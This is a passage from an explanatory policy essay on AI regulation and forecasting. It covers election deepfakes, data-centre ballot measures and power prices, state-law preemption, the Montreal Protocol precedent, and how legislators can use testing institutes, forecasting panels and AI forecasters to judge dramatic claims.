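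### Whether the laws or the warnings reduced the harm

People who issued the warnings can reply that 2024 went well because everyone was prepared. A forecast that leads people to prevent the harm will look wrong afterwards, and the number of deepfakes alone does not show whether the harm was prevented or was never likely.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants limited their legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious, or by using it to promote a candidate instead of attacking one. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote, though many were probably harmless.

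The punishment for the Biden call may also have deterred imitators. The consultant behind it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the scheme. The fine and charges were based on older laws against misleading caller identification, voter suppression and impersonating candidates, not a deepfake law. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025, which may have weakened the deterrent.

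The new state laws probably contributed least to the low number of viral election deepfakes. Britain had no special law on them and also had few viral cases. But the warnings had reached Britain too, so the comparison cannot show whether they made a difference.

Warnings about fakes can also make it easier for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake, if voters come to expect fakes everywhere. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated.

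### What the 2026 midterms add

By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads in the midterm campaign, most of them from Republicans. Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026) puts spending on them at $137 million, or about $620,000 per ad. Most had no notice to viewers that they used AI, according to *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), an article in the left-leaning outlet Raw Story.

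The warnings were partly right about what campaigns would do, but two years early. They were less accurate about who would do it. In 2024 people mostly feared anonymous tricksters and foreign governments, but the 2026 ads came from candidates and political groups that bought airtime openly.

The count includes any ad with AI-generated material, so it does not measure how many of the ads deceived anyone. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote ten days before the vote that the ads' effect on the election was still unknown. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts fear voters will believe the fakes and also begin to doubt what is real.

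The laws were also poorly suited to these ads. The Texas law of 2019 covered only the last 30 days before an election. That period began in October, but Walker's article of 9 September already discusses a deepfake in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. Congress has passed no law on AI in political ads, and an older federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring ads from candidates for federal office.

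A legislature has a better case for acting now than it had in 2024, at least for requiring a short label on realistic fake footage of a candidate. With 220 ads to study, researchers can compare states that require labels with states that don't, and run experiments to test whether labels change what viewers believe. Without such results, a ban would still be based on an effect nobody has measured.

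### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of all those who voted opposed data centre development. Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures.

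Mahoney writes that voters in all the other places banned construction or halted every planned facility. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists more varied measures. Five Ohio towns passed outright bans, and four banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for developments costing over $450 million. Some votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory.

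Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills. The national evidence for the years before 2025 is mostly against this complaint. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centres lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. The American Public Power Association describes a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis which found that, in the same years, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most.

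New demand can lower prices because much of a power bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much electricity people use. In a hypothetical example, a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, and then a data centre buys 2 billion more.

| | Before | With spare capacity | With new plant needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $600 million | $600 million | $800 million |
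| Fixed costs per kWh | 6.0 cents | 5.0 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Fuel and other running costs per kWh | 5.0 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Price per kWh | 11.0 cents | 10.5 cents | 12.2 cents |

The same data centre lowers everyone's price if the utility has capacity to spare and raises it if the utility must build expensively.

The 6% estimate is less certain than it sounds. Companies may put data centres where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centres appear to keep prices down. To avoid this bias, Watten and colleagues used only the differences in data centre growth that they could link to the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. This works if the highways affect today's electricity prices only through data centres, after allowing for population and economic output. But states with long highways also tend to have more land, some of it good for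 cheap wind power. The statistical link between highways and data centres is also weaker than economists usually want, though the result passes a test designed for weak links. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, an institute that electricity companies largely fund. All three warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

That may already have happened in part of the country. PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations will be available in future years. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in the auction for 2024–25 to $269.92 in the next, and has stayed above $300 since. PJM's independent monitor told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last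 four auctions. Spread evenly over the region's roughly 67 million people, that would be about $110 each per year, although businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay much of it.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and the whole state is in PJM, so its voters had better reasons to worry about their bills than the national studies imply. Even in PJM, data centres are only one cause of higher bills. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm, finds that household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. It attributes this to a mixture of regional causes, including storm repairs, old equipment, fuel prices and growing demand.

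However, banning data centres does almost nothing to limit a town's electricity bills. The auction sets prices across large parts of the region, so a data centre built in the next county, or in Pennsylvania, will add about as much to bills in Piqua, Ohio, as one built in Piqua.

Rules about who pays would do more. PJM's monitor wants data centres to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in 2030, assuming developers build all 371 announced projects. In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh in the summer season, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase is 0.92 cents.

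Developers will probably not build every data centre they have announced, so 1.64 cents is a high estimate. But building fewer would not shrink the increase proportionally. If developers built a quarter of those planned, the part of the increase that comes from wholesale prices would fall only from 1.12 cents to 0.67.

### Where local concerns about water hold up

Data centres' share of the national public water supply is also reassuringly small, at about 0.3%, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. But towns rely on local supplies, and individual data centres differ enormously in how much water they use. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) collected figures for 65 facilities worldwide, most of which probably belong to big technology companies.

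| | Gallons a day | Equivalent in American homes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 270 | 1 |
| Median | 121,000 | 400 |
| Mean | 436,000 | 1,450 |
| Largest | 3.9 million | 13,000 |

The right-hand column assumes a home uses 300 gallons a day. Each of the nine Ohio towns that passed bans has fewer than 13,000 homes. Data centres use most of their water on the hottest days, when everyone else needs more. A typical one evaporates about three quarters of the water it takes. So a small town has good reason to ask for the peak daily figure before it approves a project. Anyone who tells residents that data centres use hardly any water, or that they will drain the town, is treating an extreme case as typical.

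A ban on large data centres is a blunt response to worries about water, because a data centre's water use depends on its cooling system as well as its size. A limit on peak withdrawals would be more precise, but it would still miss most of the water involved, which power stations use elsewhere. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* describes an estimate that electricity generation accounts for about three quarters of the water used to run 472 large American data centres.

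These bans are not extreme laws, even where voters overestimated the harm. Each covers one town and can be repealed by a later vote, and residents may reasonably object to noise or the loss of farmland even if their bills don't rise. A permanent statewide ban would be much harder to justify on this evidence, because it would also block data centres that have spare power nearby and need little water.

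### Claims about China and the attempts to bar state laws

Dramatic claims about benefits can distort laws in the same way. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead in AI. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

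Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left preemption out of its annual defence bill, and in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is broadly right, since overriding a valid state law normally takes an act of Congress or a rule authorised by Congress.

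In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The model was evidence that Chinese developers were close behind, but not that American state laws were the reason, since hardly any state law then restricted the development of advanced models. China also has demanding rules, including registration of models before public release, so DeepSeek is poor evidence that regulated companies cannot compete.

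Supporters of the ban also often said that states were considering more than 1,000 AI bills. Most bills never pass, so counting them as laws makes the same error as treating every troublesome boy in Philadelphia as a future killer. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, and many of these concerned narrow subjects such as deepfakes or governments' own use of AI.

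Supporters of the claim about China also did not say how many months state laws would delay AI progress, or what would count as losing. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to raise American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. By a rough calculation, if state laws delayed those gains by one month, the economy would be about 0.07% smaller, a loss of some $20 billion a year. That would be enough to justify overriding a law that caused such a delay and did little good, but nobody has shown that a duty to publish a safety plan causes a delay of a month.

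Ten years was also much further ahead than anyone could forecast AI's progress. A similar ban passed in May 2015 would have taken effect before a computer had beaten a top professional at Go and lasted until after chatbots had hundreds of millions of users. Congress could have repealed the ban early, but only if both chambers and the president agreed.

The worry about conflicting state laws is still reasonable, particularly for small companies that cannot afford lawyers in every state. A federal law that replaces state rules with adequate national ones would address it. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a draft in June 2026, would partly do this. Its three-year override covers only state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, the leading developers would face audits twice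 a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Few people outside the industry liked the draft. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the midterms, but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

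### An alarming forecast that was right

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The claim sounded far-fetched and manufacturers disputed it, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

Molina and Rowland had described a process that other scientists could check step by step. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone but is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Within about two years, researchers had found both CFCs and a telltale chlorine compound in the upper atmosphere.

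The size of the danger remained very uncertain. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The next year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because the models all left out the reactions on icy clouds that caused the worst losses. A legislature waiting for the estimates to settle would have seen the most reassuring one in 1984, a year before the ozone hole was reported.

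Governments also acted in stages. The first American ban covered products that had cheap substitutes. In 1987 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review the science at least every four years. Members could tighten the limits on these chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. They agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs altogether, and in 1992 brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

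The protocol's supporters can also show that it worked, which nobody can do for the laws on election deepfakes. Scientists have measured the decline of ozone-destroying chlorine since the 1990s, and in 2009 NASA researchers calculated that without the treaty two thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. According to a United Nations assessment, the ozone layer over Antarctica should recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

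## How legislators can get calibrated information, and whether they use it

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol have their own scientific panels to inform them, but legislators working on AI have to piece together information from companies, campaigners, research offices, government testers, international reports and forecasters. Hardly any of these sources both have access to the newest models and publish probabilities for the models' effects.

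### Companies, campaigners and hearings

Legislators in 48 American states introduced at least 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff often ask for help knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI. Company briefings supply much of the information they lack. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, though Meta and Google also lobby on many other subjects.

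Legislators can't ignore AI companies, which know things about their unreleased models that nobody else knows. But they need to ask what each company wants. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* notes that on 9 September OpenAI urged a number of congressional offices to act. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements. It may sincerely want them and also prefer rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

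Campaigners also brief legislators. *Cheat Sheet*, an advocate's notes for talking to Congress about AI risk, reports that one in three of those briefed took a public stance afterwards. This doesn't show how persuasive the briefings were, because politicians who agree to be briefed are probably more sympathetic than the rest.

Public hearings put witnesses on the record and let opponents question them, but they rarely examine an issue in depth. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI-made pornography, and a third about AI that might refuse on moral grounds to help the armed forces kill (Rep. Min's office, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Each of these concerns requires different evidence and probably a different law.

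Even famous testimony may change little. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a licensing law.

### How the sources compare

The ratings in this table are rough. Independence here means independence from AI companies, not from governments.

| Source | Independent? | Speed | Sees unreleased models? | Gives probabilities? |
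|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company witnesses | No | Days | Yes, their own | Rarely |
| Congressional Research Service | Yes | Days or weeks | No | Rarely |
| Congressional Budget Office | Yes | Days to months | No | Sometimes |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Yes | Often over a year | No | Rarely |
| Government testing institutes | Mostly, but companies control access | Weeks | Some | Rarely |
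| International AI Safety Report | Mostly | Yearly, with updates | No | Rarely |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly | Yearly | No | Too new to tell |
| Forecasting panels | Mostly | Weeks or months | No | Yes |
| AI forecasters | Partly, since many run on AI companies' models | Minutes | No | Yes |

A legislature could avoid some of these weaknesses by combining sources. For example, a testing institute could confidentially share its results on an unreleased model with a forecasting panel, which could then estimate the effects of releasing it.

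### Offices inside the legislature

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early signs of the likely benefits and harms of new technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Committee leaders requested studies, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The OTA produced about 750 reports in the 23 years it existed.

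In *The OTA Legacy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) describes its analysis as deeper and more technical than that of the two larger research agencies. The General Accounting Office mostly evaluated existing programmes, and the Congressional Research Service answered questions quickly. The OTA closed on 29 September 1995, after a new Republican majority led by Newt Gingrich cut its funding.

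The Office of Technology Assessment's best-documented influence on a law concerns lie detectors. Its *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), requested by the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of a House committee, found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them, and supporters of the ban cited the study. It is hard to say how much difference the study made, because five years had passed and unions had also campaigned for the ban.

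The polygraph study is still a good model for studies of AI. Both parties had asked for it, so neither could easily dismiss it as the other side's research. The OTA also examined only whether the tests worked and left questions of privacy and ethics to the legislators.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) set up a technology team in 2019 to take on some of the OTA's old work, and the team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but does not fully replace the OTA. An outside study for Congress recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and creating an office for a science adviser. But the CRS notes that the study did not evaluate bringing back the OTA.

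The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. That is slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. Such an office can work quickly. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release.

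The Congressional Budget Office has more direct influence, because Congress's own rules make its cost estimates hard to avoid. In 2017 it estimated that a House bill to replace the Affordable Care Act would leave 24 million more people without health insurance by 2026. Opponents often quoted the figure, and the repeal effort narrowly failed in the Senate. The office also compares its old economic forecasts with what happened, so legislators can see how far off it tends to be, but no office in Congress does this for forecasts about AI.

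### Testers and scientific panels

Government testing institutes can examine models before the public sees them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview, is exempt from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete for technical staff. But it depends on companies voluntarily giving it access, and it measures models' capabilities more than their effects once released. Its results have influenced official warnings, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's in December. They have had less chance to influence legislation, because Britain has no general AI law. The SAFE AI Act would give the American institute, CAISI, a formal role, but Congress hasn't passed it.

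The *International AI Safety Report* came out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers, who comment on drafts. The writers decide the final text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The report doesn't recommend policies.

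The International AI Safety Report is hard to keep current as AI advances. The first edition covers evidence only up to early December 2024. OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model later that month, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication in January. The team began to issue shorter updates between editions, but this did not solve the problem. The second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so its account of AI hacking was soon out of date.

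The report's most visible link to a law is in California, where the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 cited the first edition. But the citation doesn't show that the report changed the group's advice.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must report every year without prescribing policy. The panel could be most useful to countries without their own testing institute. It is too new for anyone to judge its effect on legislation.

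### Forecasting panels

Panels such as LEAP publish probabilities that anyone can score later. Nobody seems to have traced an AI law to one of these forecasts, but they may still help legislators by narrowing disagreement among experts. Parry and colleagues asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial on novices and viruses, and found that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak spanned a much narrower range.

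In the 2022 tournament, months of argument about human extinction changed few minds. The trial probably changed more because it gave people a new fact, though a question about 2028 is also easier to agree on than one about 2100. A committee that wants experts to agree may do better to fund an experiment than another debate.

### AI forecasters

The newest source of probabilities is AI. An AI forecaster is usually a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that makes it break a question into parts, search for evidence and combine several estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one built by FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated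 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of human superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The test includes "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI had the best overall score of any AI and was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

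A test comparing Cassi's overall accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance 41% of the time. So the test gives no good evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which tend to be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it had to estimate statistically how they would have performed on later questions, and that such estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but its point about the old baseline is sound. The institute planned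 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI forecasters copy prediction markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Few bills have a prediction market, so an AI that relies on market prices might do much worse on the questions legislators care about.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot teams' scores against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

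| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment had written in July that Metaculus's professionals led every tournament by a large margin, but that was no longer true of the spring tournament. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal. A team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

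In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP later reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. Their prediction has held so far, since they expected a near tie, but it will become doubtful if the bots keep improving.

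### Where AI forecasts are weakest

An AI that does well in these contests may not be able to forecast the effects of a bill. Developers can make an AI look accurate by testing it on past events, because its training data may include the outcomes. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the San Francisco Federal Reserve, compared this kind of test with forecasts of future American inflation. ChatGPT did about as well as standard methods on past periods, but its forecasts of the future were mostly inaccurate and out of date. A general chatbot is not a specialised forecaster, but the finding is a good reason to ask any seller for forecasts made before the events.

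Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The institute's experts thought AI had since improved but was still behind the best superforecasters. They are now using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, to study whether AI can predict the effect of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times, which a legislature cannot do with a law.

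Like people, AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI. Alexander writes that in early summer, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

For now, AI forecasters are more useful for short, checkable questions, such as whether a standards body will meet its deadline or whether a court will block a law. They are cheap enough for a committee to get forecasts from several and compare them. The format of Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is worth copying because it presents forecasts from experts, a forecasting community and three AI companies side by side, with the AIs' reasons, so readers can see where the forecasts differ.

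Many officials already consult AI, though probably not AI built for forecasting. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that this puts AI level with experts and web searches. The survey doesn't show whether their views became more accurate.

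Good forecasts may also change fewer minds than their makers hope. Two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow AI at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are spending heavily on such a treaty, admits that he rejected the forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with one of his beliefs.

### Whether officials use evidence

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) ran an experiment with the mayors of 1,818 towns at a convention, inviting a random subset to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the control group were using such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a town used them by 10 percentage points.

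Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised the use of reminder letters by about four percentage points (0.38 × 10). That is still a lot for a 45-minute session. But the letters are cheap and hardly anyone opposes them, and a trusted association of towns had organised the session. A study might not persuade the same mayors to adopt a policy that a powerful industry opposes.

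In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate the effects of programmes for young children. The officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study. After seeing the results, most changed their estimates, giving more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

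Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how well officials interpret such results. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the others were aid staff and researchers. Each person estimated the effect of a programme, saw new results and estimated it again.

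Someone who updates correctly gives more weight to a more precise study. Suppose a legislator expects a retraining scheme to raise employment by 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds a rise of 8. The weight to put on the study is the variance of the legislator's belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. If the study's standard error is 1, the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 7.2. If the standard error is 4, the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the new estimate is 4.8.

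Vivalt and Coville found that people took too little account of how precise results were. They also gave more weight to results that exceeded their expectations than to results that fell short. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone reasoning correctly from the same starting beliefs would, with 95% ranges that were 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but started out more optimistic and more certain. Researchers showed much the same biases.

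People took better account of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. A briefing on the laboratory trial of AI and viruses might therefore work better if it began by saying that only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks.

Dorssom, Kirkland and Zelizer (2025), in *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, compared what American legislators and the public believed various proposals would cost. Legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, and they reasoned no better than the public. Expert research made their beliefs more accurate. When they voted on bills, however, they seemed to rely on accurate beliefs, which the paper attributes to legislative procedures. If the same is true of AI, attaching a forecast to every major AI bill, as Congress does with cost estimates, might achieve more than sending legislators on courses.

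The closest experiment on AI itself took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as one about police wrongly arresting a man because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The stories raised engagement by 34% and the expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that either worked better.

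Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether people clicked on links or signed up for a webinar, so the experiment shows what gets legislators' attention but not what changes their votes. Stories aren't necessarily misleading, and the wrongful arrest did happen, but an adviser who tells such a story should also say how many such cases are known and how many searches were run.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a short account on the London School of Economics' website, adds that legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. The ones with the least access to information were therefore harder to reach. Party made no difference to whether legislators preferred ethical or economic arguments, but that may not last. Signs that AI policy might be losing its early bipartisan character prompted a later study,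 *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states.

Politicians also don't want every kind of information. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) describes a field experiment in which most of the state legislators studied did not care about learning what the public thought. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on whether a calibrated forecast changes a vote on an AI bill. A legislature could run one cheaply by sending the forecast to a random half of its members before a debate.

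### How to question a dramatic claim

A legislator who hears a striking prediction can learn a lot by asking when the event is supposed to happen and how it would be measured. The *Cheat Sheet* tells advocates to mention a "10-25% chance of civilizational catastrophe", which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, but it doesn't give a date or define the catastrophe. The date matters because a 10% chance by 2030 would call for very different laws from a 10% chance by 2200.

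It also helps to check exactly what a number measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that, in a 2026 survey, 40% of national security professionals saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people. A hurried speechwriter could easily misreport this as a 40% chance of catastrophe.

A speaker's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but not to reject it. The speaker's record is often more informative. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger counts both predictions as misses. People with such a record may be right about what is coming but expect it too soon, so a legislator could take their predictions seriously but assume somewhat later dates.

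Suppose a witness tells a committee that AI is about to wipe out payroll clerk jobs. When the committee asks for a date and a measure, the witness predicts that official statistics will show half as many payroll clerks in five years. Few occupations have shrunk that quickly. American travel agents lost about half their jobs after the internet let people book their own flights, but the decline took more than ten years. This low base rate doesn't prove the witness wrong, but the witness should be able to explain why payroll will be different.

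The committee can then separate the claim into steps and ask for the chance of each one, assuming the steps before it have happened.

| Step, within five years | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 0.7 |
| Employers then adopt it | 0.4 |
| They then cut staff enough to halve the occupation | 0.5 |

The chance that all three happen is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.14. So even a witness who is right to be fairly confident about the technology could be wrong to present the job losses as likely. If a company demonstrated that its AI could do all of a payroll clerk's work, the estimate would rise only to 0.20. If surveys then showed that most employers had adopted it, the estimate would rise to 0.50, so the committee would learn more from a good survey of employers than from another test score.

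The calculation leaves out other ways the number of payroll clerks could halve. Travel agents mostly lost work because customers stopped needing them, not because agencies replaced staff with software. Payroll work could move abroad, or new companies could automate it from the start instead of hiring clerks. If there is a 5% chance of halving some other way when the three steps don't all happen, the total probability is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.05, or about 0.18.

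Small errors in the steps also compound. The true product is 0.07 if every estimate is 0.1 too high, and 0.24 if every estimate is 0.1 too low. The outcome probably won't happen, but it easily could, so a committee that reports 14% should also give the range.

A worse mistake is to forget that each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone asked for the overall chance that employers will adopt payroll AI might say 0.28, having already allowed for the chance that AI can't do the work (0.7 × 0.4). The same person would put the overall chance of halving the occupation by this route at 0.14. Multiplying 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.14 counts the same doubts several times and gives less than 0.03, about a fifth of the correct 0.14.

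People can also make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of 35%. At 97% each, the combined chance would be 74%, and few people can tell a 90% step from a 97% one. FutureSearch's AI may have made this mistake when it explained its forecast about colds as a chain of requirements that all had to succeed. Forecasters can check for this by also estimating the final outcome directly and looking for the reason if the two answers are far apart.

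The committee should keep the estimates for each step as well as the total. If payroll employment has hardly changed two years later, members can check whether AI was worse at the work than they expected, employers were slow to buy it, or employers bought it but kept their clerks.
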